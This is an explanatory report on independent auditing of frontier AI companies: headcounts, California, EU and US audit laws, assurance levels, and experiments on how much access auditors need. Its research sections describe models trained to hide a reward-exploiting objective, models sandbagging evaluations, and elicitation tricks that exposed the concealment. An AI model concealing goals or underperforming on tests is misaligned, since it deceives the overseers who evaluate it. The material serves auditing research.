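Anthropic has more examiners per employee than the bank had. But much of the activity at Anthropic now comes from AI agents. There were 30,000 of them at work in August, or 5,000 for each of METR's six examiners. The examiners can use AI for much of the reading, but this brings all the difficulties that the Hugging Face investigators ran into.

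The difference in powers is greater. A national bank can't turn its examiners away. They can look into all its affairs and question its staff under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its executives. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, and if it finds something alarming, the most it can do is publish. Bank examiners can't do that, because American law keeps their reports on individual banks confidential. Publishing may put considerable pressure on a company that has just sold shares to the public.

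The banks' fees are also relevant to the argument about Accenture. National banks pay for their own supervision, but they can't choose the supervisor or stop paying after a harsh report. Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators, and no law requires them to renew an agreement after a harsh report.

Even examiners with legal powers can look in the wrong place. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's chief investment office lost more than $6 billion, and according to the Times, regulators had stationed none of the 110 examiners there. Six people will have to leave much more unchecked. METR couldn't easily send more people, either, because a team of six at each of the accord's five signatories other than Nvidia would take 30 people, five more than METR's whole technical staff.

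## Laws that call for auditors: California, the European Union and the US Congress

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who work inside them, but several governments want to require outside examination or have started to. Their rules cover independence, deadlines and redactions in detail, but none specifies how many auditors are needed. They require "sufficient" expertise or an "adequate" number of evaluators and leave an agency or a company to decide what that means.

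### California's two laws

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, by January 1, 2028, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether applicants have staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise" and are independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay auditors at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

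The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's speed probably wouldn't count as a covered audit, so METR could repeat it without registering.

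Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor, and SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement. California has deliberately chosen to restrict who may do audits before creating any demand for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, an analysis of an earlier version, explains that the registry would identify reliable auditors in case a future law required audits.

California had previously tried starting with audit requirements. Early versions of four bills, including SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, contained them, but later versions did not. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) gives a possible reason, quoting a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of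 a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

The Chamber's two objections are hard to satisfy together. It opposed the registry as "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards, Citizen Portal reports. It also opposed a version of SB 813 that would have created a commission to write standards, arguing that no seven people could have all the expertise required. The second objection was reasonable, and the final law has no commission. Instead, the agency will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But if auditing has to wait for standards, the experts now available will still have to start writing them.

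The shortage of experts also complicates the rules on independence. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The signed version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and from having interests that would be expected to impair their independence. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. Under the earlier version, Joe Benton, who announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in September, couldn't have done a covered audit of Anthropic until well into 2027. That would have protected METR's independence, but stopped one of its best-informed people from auditing the company he knows best.

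Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster and to consult outside experts on stronger laws. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November with advice from a panel of four. The report recommends mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would turn state standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

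The state could revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical expertise. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on two other parts of the report, incident reporting and shutdown powers.

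### Europe's exception for missing evaluators

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

For each systemic risk, that chapter requires companies to test their models and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. The Code specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they test for, experience evaluating models, and adequate information security. Few people who understand pathogens have also tested language models, so a company may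 need a different evaluator for each risk.

The Code makes two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also go ahead without them if it starts looking early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

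The rule is realistic for a field with so few evaluators, since the alternative would be to delay a model's release when evaluators such as METR were too busy to test it. But it gives companies little reason to make the work attractive to evaluators. A company could offer them five days at short notice, with strict limits on publication, and truthfully report that nobody qualified had accepted. The European Commission's AI Office would then have to judge whether the offer had been reasonable.

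### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would create two audit duties.

The first applies to "large" frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and taken in more than $50 million. An independent auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Under a literal reading, an accounting firm with two such contractors might qualify.

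The second duty would apply to "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion. They would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework and other precautions are good enough, including for models they use only internally. The verifier would report at least every six months. It would have seven days to file another report if new information overturned one of its conclusions, and 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Those deadlines would be hard to meet without people who follow the company all year.

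Verifiers would have a legal right of access to companies' unredacted records, systems and staff, which METR can't demand from Anthropic. Companies that refused could face fines of up to $1 million a day. A verifier would also have to show that it is independent of the whole AI industry. Accenture might not qualify, because it brings Claude to its corporate clients, and regulators would have to decide whether METR's free use of companies' models counts against its independence.

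The bill's sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Very large developers wouldn't have to retain one until a year after the government had licensed the first verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers and whether they could meet demand.

This clause is weak because one verifier with room for one client would start the time limit for every company. If five companies needed a verifier and only one could get one, the other four would be breaking the law through no fault of their own, or the government would have to license less qualified applicants. A better trigger would be licensed verifiers having enough room for all the companies covered. The yearly compliance audits have no such trigger, and companies would have to arrange the first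 within a year of the law's enactment.

The bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action by early September. Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote that month, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

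It would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this provision targets. SB 315 requires yearly compliance audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, a requirement that neither of California's new laws includes. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who supports California's plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws before the new members take their seats.

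A single national audit would save scarce auditors from having to examine the same company separately for Illinois, California and Washington. States could get much of that benefit by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 already directs California's agency to accept substantially similar reports where practicable.

### Four levels of assurance

The number of people an audit needs depends on how sure the auditor has to be. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much an auditor takes on trust. For example, an auditor might accept or test a company's claim that its monitoring software checks everything its agents do.

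At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly draws conclusions about a particular system. The auditor might run the monitor on transcripts the company selected and accept its assurance that they are typical. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident began in a similar position, with about 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI.

AAL-2 requires the auditor to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor might draw the sample independently, interview the engineers who maintain the monitor and ask whether any agents run outside it. Such an audit needs someone who knows how to examine an organisation, as well as people who can test models.

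At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. In the example, that could mean checking that the company's logs were complete before sampling them. An AAL-4 auditor would have to be able to rule out significant deception, such as a company falsifying its logs for the audit. This would require specialists in computer security and hardware as well as AI.

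Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Researchers would have to develop the methods for AAL-3 and AAL-4 first, so hiring more auditors would not be enough to reach those levels. The FRONTIER Act's half-yearly assessments seem closest to AAL-2, because verifiers could demand unredacted records and would judge the whole company.

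Brundage and colleagues also want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without losing quality. They recommend an accreditation programme with tiers and specialties, and public analyses of how many auditors there are and how good their audits are. A legislature would need that information to choose a sensible start date for compulsory audits, but at present it would have to rely on rough counts like McAleese's.

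### Who would check the audits?

A regulator needs technical staff of its own to recognise a poor audit. Among public bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute is the strongest on technical staff. In 2025 it reported having more than 100, more than twice the 50 full-time equivalents that McAleese estimated. But the institute mostly tests models itself, by agreement with the companies, and no British law gives it the job of judging other people's audits.

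The EU's AI Office has to judge whether companies comply with the AI Act. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also deals with matters other than frontier safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's body for testing frontier models, doesn't appear to publish a comparable figure.

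An earlier draft of the American legislation would have had the Center license verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose office doesn't exist yet. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on safety frameworks, on licensing verifiers and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. Applicants would then submit their test methods, and the office would need someone able to judge whether those methods were good.

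California's Government Operations Agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier version of the bill. That would pay for 25 to 50 employees if each cost $200,000 including overheads. Many of them would presumably process registrations and complaints, which takes different skills from repeating a test for deception.

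Public bodies will have to recruit some of their experts from the companies and evaluators they oversee. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53, notes that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. A regulator that hired ten experienced evaluators would judge audits better, but losing them would weaken an organisation as small as METR.

### How many auditors would a mandate need?

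The FRONTIER Act is specific enough for a rough estimate of the demand for auditors. The estimate here assumes that five companies count as very large: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the signatories of the White House accord other than Nvidia. It also assumes that ten companies, including these five, count as large. The figure of ten is a guess, and Microsoft and Amazon could well raise the number of very large companies to seven.

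The number of full-time auditors needed is the number of companies, times the audits each needs in a year, times the people on each audit, times the months each audit takes, divided by 12. The bill sets a minimum number of audits but not the size of the teams or the time they need, so the table uses three sets of assumptions.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Team for each half-yearly assessment | 6 people, 2 months | 12 people, 4 months | 40 people, 6 months |
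| FTEs for 5 companies | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Team for each yearly compliance audit | 3 people, 1 month | 6 people, 2 months | 12 people, 3 months |
| FTEs for 10 companies | 2.5 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total FTEs** | **12.5** | **50** | **230** |

A light assessment would take about twice as much work as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, which covered a single question. That seems too little for a judgement on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the company's management. A medium assessment would take as much work as two teams like the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI for four months. A heavy assessment would put 40 people in each company all year, as many as the New York Fed had at JPMorgan in 2012.

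The middle estimate of 50 people happens to equal the combined staff of METR and Apollo in McAleese's 2025 count. Both organizations have probably grown since, but to supply that many people they would still have to give up much of their other work, including research on better tests. If auditors spent half their time on such research, the middle estimate would double to 100.

If all five middle-sized assessments took place in the same four months, they would occupy 60 people at once, compared with an average of 40 over the year. Verifiers could avoid this by staggering their reports, but they couldn't control the timing of incidents or new models.

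The European duty adds to the total because it applies to models. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each release three models a year that need outside testing, and two people each spend 20 business days testing every model for each of the four risks. That is 1,920 person-days, or only about nine FTEs, but they would have to include specialists in each risk who were available at short notice.

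Even the heavy estimate requires fewer auditors than the 370 or more junior people who might join interpretability and evaluation organisations each year. Experienced people to lead the audits are harder to find. With one lead for every six auditors, the middle estimate requires eight or nine leads and the heavy estimate almost 40.

### Should the mandate or the auditors come first?

Supporters of an early audit mandate can argue that people won't train for jobs that don't exist. Accenture's five-year plan with Anthropic suggests that a large firm will enter the field quickly when somebody pays. A legal duty would also give smaller evaluators customers, and METR's president expects clear regulation to make AI company employees more willing to move to outside evaluators.

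Anthropic has moved towards this view. In 2024 it argued that governments, companies and academics should develop a testing regime gradually, by trying out prototypes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing modelled on aircraft regulation. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a rule's enactment, and would help new evaluators get started.

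Compulsory audits can also be shallow. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to meet a legal requirement. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that strong legal requirements prevent companies from testing just for show.

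Both can be right, depending on what the law requires. A company can satisfy a duty to hire an auditor by paying for a thin report. That is harder if the auditor has a right to see everything and must tell the government what was missing. The FRONTIER Act requires both this access and this reporting. But it also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, so a careless verifier would mainly risk its licence.

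People who want mandatory AI audits most often compare them to financial audits. At a California hearing, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an AI policy group, argued that businesses couldn't work without audited accounts. The United States made audits compulsory for companies selling shares to the public in the 1930s, and the profession grew with the demand. But accounting was already an established profession with agreed methods. Even so, Congress didn't create an independent inspector of auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, until 2002, in response to the Enron scandal. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, preferably before a comparable scandal occurs.

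Credit ratings are a more worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, fears that AI companies could do the same with evaluators, and wants companies and governments to pool funding for evaluations. This happened with bonds even though there were enough people to rate them, and training thousands of AI auditors wouldn't prevent it either if each company could still choose the most lenient.

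The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit could start at different times. Accounting firms have many people who could check whether a company followed its own framework, and AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements. With a few technical specialists on each team, these compliance audits could probably begin within a year or so. Judging whether the framework is good enough requires people who understand how models fail, and accountants would need more than a checklist to learn that. It makes sense to announce the requirement for these assessments now, so that evaluators can recruit and train, but to start it only when there are enough verifiers for every company.

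Even then, a small number of verifiers would be hard to discipline. If a regulator revoked the licence of one of only two verifiers, several companies could lose theirs at once, and the other might not have the staff to take them on, so the regulator would be tempted to overlook poor work. California is considering having the state assign auditors. This would stop companies from choosing a lenient one, but it would not increase the number of auditors available.

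## What access adds to skill: experiments with auditors and models

Laws that require audits also have to decide what auditors may see. Deep access worries companies, and few people know how to use it, so it matters how much it helps auditors. Researchers have tried to measure this by planting a problem in a model and varying what auditors could see.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues started the debate with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so an auditor with black-box access can find failures but can't show that there are none. With white-box access, the auditor can also calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, or train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability the developer suppressed comes back.

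One of their examples is a chatbot that adjusts its opinions to the user's politics. A black-box auditor could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but would learn only how it answers the questions asked. A white-box auditor could train probes to tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was conservative or liberal. If no probe could tell, the model would probably have no basis for pandering to either side. A successful probe wouldn't prove that the model panders, because a model may register a user's politics without acting on it.

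Cen and Alur (2024) were more cautious in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, calling black-box access the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They left open when an auditor needs deeper access.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of a game in which teams with different access audited the same model. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that rates answers during training, even where users would want something else.

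The preparation took several months. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish. They then trained it to exploit these flaws, and finally to hide that it was doing so, even under hostile questioning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the secrecy also served the objective of exploiting the flaws. One of the invented flaws was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training may have distorted a model's behaviour.

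Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and samples of its training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only black-box access, didn't find it despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead authors, described such audits as a few days' work for a team.

Auditors could find it in more than one way. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activations into simpler parts, called features, that people can try to label. Features that became active when the model exploited a flaw led auditors to the training documents about reward models. Searching the training data by meaning sometimes led them to the same documents, according to United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*.

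Another method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant, so the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the secret, in 1.2 percent of samples. Sheshadri and colleagues report that a related method, having the model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, revealed something in 11.4 percent of samples. At that rate, an auditor who took 20 samples would have about a 91 percent chance of getting at least one that revealed something.

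Neither trick requires the weights, but both require control over the hidden markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, which customer interfaces usually add automatically. Without such tricks, a black-box auditor sees a model that puts chocolate in odd places and doesn't explain why. Each oddity looks like bad taste. The documents that connected them were in the training data, and the fourth team's inability to search that data probably explains much of its failure.

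The game shows that people can find a hidden objective if they have the weights and training data, but it is much weaker evidence that they need them. Even if access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the black-box team. The three successful teams all had both weights and data, so the result doesn't show how much each helped. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident also wouldn't come with documents explaining it.

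More games would help, but each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* says it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics, which is one reason AI agents later played the same game.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose deeper access raises a team's chance of success from 25 to 75 percent, which would be a huge effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 15 teams with each kind of access. With three people per team, that is 90 people, equal to 40 percent of the 222 FTEs McAleese counted at interpretability and evaluation organisations.

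Marks hopes that a company will one day be able to support the claim that its model has no hidden goals by giving the model to everyone known to be good at finding them. In a field this small, many of those people would work for that company or a competitor.

### The same auditors with more access

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a second game, run mainly by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the auditors got more access halfway through. Three or four auditors received five models. An opposing team had trained two of the models to hide some of their ability in tests, which is called sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though some behaved in odd ways meant to arouse suspicion.

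In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, question the models and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. They judged one model in five correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. They wrote that they were confident only one model should be released, but that model was one of the two hiding their ability.

In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They corrected two of their judgements but abandoned the one that had been right, so they finished with two correct out of five. Some of that small improvement may be due to the extra hours.

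Training was still the auditors' most useful form of access. Training on a single worked example was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full ability. But training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. The auditors also ran out of time, and later analysis suggests they would probably have caught the other sandbagging model if they had run the same test on one more set of tasks.

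The auditors already had white-box probes in the first phase. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also gave false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Although the auditors were specialists who had prepared their methods in advance, they couldn't get much out of the activations.

### Letting AI do the auditing

Researchers can repeat an experiment far more often if the auditor is an AI system. Sheshadri and colleagues made this easier by rebuilding Anthropic's flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The new version is less likely to reveal its secret, and the tricks that had worked on the original uncovered almost nothing. The researchers found a feature that became active when the model exploited a flaw, but they knew what to look for and aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditor who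 didn't.

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used the rebuilt model to compare a reviewer outside a model with one inside it. Both had to decide whether an answer exploited one of the invented flaws. The outside reviewer was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. It was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, but it caught only 46 percent of the answers that exploited a flaw.

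The researchers built the inside reviewer by training a small set of extra weights that they could switch on after the model had answered. This let the reviewer draw on what the model had learned. It was right 96 percent of the time, and its written reviews often named the flaw. Not all of its lead over the outside reviewer comes from access, because only the inside reviewer had trained on examples of misbehaviour.

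*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite. An AI auditor had to identify planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models. With ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write many different texts for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58 percent without access to the activations. None of the white-box tools did as well, and one that altered activations to make the target more honest cut the rate to 22 percent.

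The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It sometimes neglected its tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. The British auditors had similar trouble with their probes. Dietz and colleagues' reviewer avoided these problems because it had been trained to use the evidence. Access to activations seems to help a great deal when the auditor has a reliable way to read them, and may not help at all otherwise.

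### Trading access for data

In November 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho) tested whether an auditor who can't get deep access can make up for it with something else. Cen also co-wrote the 2024 case for black-box access as a minimum.

No human auditors took part. A probe, in this case a small neural network trained to answer one audit question, stood in for them. The researchers chose a question and a measure of success, and then varied three resources:

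- access (ℓ), from the model's final output alone, through its more detailed scores, to the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output
- data (n), the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor
- compute (p), the number of adjustable values in the probe

They trained probes for every combination of the three, with 64 runs each, and took the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Then they drew lines through combinations with equal scores, like contour lines on a map. If a line connects little access and much data to more access and less data, an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra access doesn't change the score, the auditor has no reason to ask for it.

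The first question was how differently a model treats two groups of people. If f(x) is the model's prediction for person x, the fairness gap is

Δ = | average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 2 |.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Larger probes reduced the estimate's error by 0.02 to 0.10. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

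We would expect this because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without looking inside the model. In a simple comparison of averages, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so 100 queries give one fifth of the error that 4 queries give.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) measures something different, though its result seems to contradict this one. It reports that models that had shown little bias in black-box tests showed substantial bias after researchers adjusted the models' activations. Counting outputs measures the gap on the cases tested, while changing the activations can reveal a tendency that those cases didn't bring out. For example, a lender's model could treat men and women alike on every application an auditor sends and still have a bias that would affect other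 applications.

In the second task, the company cheats. For example, the auditor asks for the model's answer on one loan applicant, and the company sends the answer for a similar applicant who got the opposite result. The probe has to detect the swap. Its score, called AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

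With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe's score stayed at about 0.5 however much data or compute it had. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by a further 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. These gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is much better than guessing but a poor basis for accusing a company of fraud. Using more than about 100 queries per model added little, and a larger probe rarely helped.

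The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models had judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Data and access could partly replace each other here, as the average scores show:

| Average AUROC | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

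Access to one layer of activations helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. This could save human auditors a lot of work. At two minutes per transcript, someone would need 100 hours to label 3,000 transcripts as honest or dishonest, but only a little over three hours to label 100.

Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access brought both to about 0.99. If a law set the level of access based on tests of Gemma, auditors of Mistral's model might get too little access.

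The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on, such as a model denying that it knew an answer. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so a score of 0.99 in the laboratory is weak evidence that a probe would work in a real investigation.

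The exchange rates may not apply to frontier models. The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. "Compute" meant the size of a probe, which had at most about 30,000 adjustable values per block in the lie-detection task. That is very different from the $400,000 of model use that the Hugging Face investigators needed. The contour lines show whichever of 64 runs did best on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run to trust. A better method than these probes, however, might get more out of the same resources. The experiment didn't vary the auditor's skill or the number of days available, the two things evaluators most often lack.

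### A few insiders or many outsiders

The later experiments support Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient, but only for some audit questions. Black-box access failed when someone had hidden the problem, as with Anthropic's secretive model and a company that swapped its answers. It was nearly enough for measuring a fairness gap, and access to a single layer detected lies almost as well as full access did.

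The argument that white-box access can help show that a problem is absent has been tested less. Only the British game asked auditors to clear whole models, and in its first phase they wrongly suspected all three harmless ones.

Goyal and colleagues describe ways to organise audits, ranging from a small group of embedded evaluators with significant access, such as METR's six people at Anthropic, to many outside auditors with less access but more independence.

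Having more auditors helps when there is evidence for them to find. If 20 outside teams each had an independent 10 percent chance of discovering a problem, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one of them would find it. But if the outputs contain no evidence of the problem, all 20 will miss it. In the swapped-answer task, even a thousand auditors would have been guessing if they saw only yes-or-no answers.

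This suggests dividing the work by question. Outsiders can measure bias, flattery and harmful advice, where the output is what matters and many testers will think of more situations than a few. The embedded evaluators can concentrate on concealment. They could also check that the answers outsiders receive come from the model the company says it is testing, which would make their black-box results more trustworthy.

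One compromise would be to give more outsiders limited access to the activations. This is attractive because one layer brought most of the benefit in the lie-detection experiments. But it would help only people who can use activations, and judging by the headcounts, there aren't many.

### Why companies refuse, and what might reassure them

Companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. They also fear theft, since anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Casper and colleagues add that companies want to avoid the embarrassment or lawsuits that could follow if an auditor found poor performance or careless risk management. Charnock, Casper and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that wider access also strains security and capacity.

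Black-box access also carries these risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary interfaces to extract training data, work out properties of a model and train cheaper imitations of it. A company that sells access to millions of strangers already accepts some leakage, though losing the weights would be far worse.

One of the three kinds of protection Casper and colleagues propose is software that lets auditors run analyses on the company's computers and see the results, but not copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. The difficulty is deciding which results are safe to release. A small part of the weights may reveal little, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes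 over particular requests.

The second option is a secure room at the company, where auditors can use the model more flexibly than through software. But they have to be there in person, a limit the Hugging Face investigators also ran into. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites.

The third is legal. Financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules, with penalties for breaking them. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies' own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. That is a fair point, but a company has more influence over its employees than over a visiting auditor. They also concede that, without outside legal rules, a company's protections might not bind auditors as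 firmly.

These measures can protect weights and secrets, but a company that mainly fears an embarrassing result will still refuse access unless a law or an important customer requires it. That requirement also has to be specific. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. They propose three standard levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and leave the time allowed for an evaluation to be agreed separately. Goyal and colleagues would go further and specify access, data and compute together for each audit question.

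Outside researchers who test models without an agreement need a different kind of protection. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and others for a "safe harbor", under which people who test a model in good faith wouldn't risk being sued or losing their accounts. It wouldn't give them more access to the model, but it would require little of companies and could make more people willing to use the access they already have.

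## Open models and shared tools for looking inside them

Researchers can study an open-weight model without negotiating with a company, and no company can set a deadline or redact the results. But running a large model takes expensive computers, and inspecting it takes software that researchers once had to write themselves. Free tools now handle much of the work of running and inspecting these models.

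### Four free tools

TransformerLens, a programming library that Neel Nanda created, lets users load an open model, record the activations at any layer, change them and see how the output changes, all with a few lines of Python. One MATS applicant used it to alter individual neurons in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in a project that took about 20 hours over eight days, according to *Do we need sparsity afterall*. Users still have to know Python and understand roughly what each part of a network does.

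Large models also need more memory than most people's computers have. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, and one with a trillion weights 2,000 gigabytes. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared computers. A user writes a script on a laptop with the service's nnsight library, and the service runs the script and sends back the model's activations.

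Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a set of ready-made sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features. Training them takes a lot of computing power and some trial and error. DeepMind published hundreds for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and a second set for Gemma 3 in December 2025, so a student can study the features without first training autoencoders.

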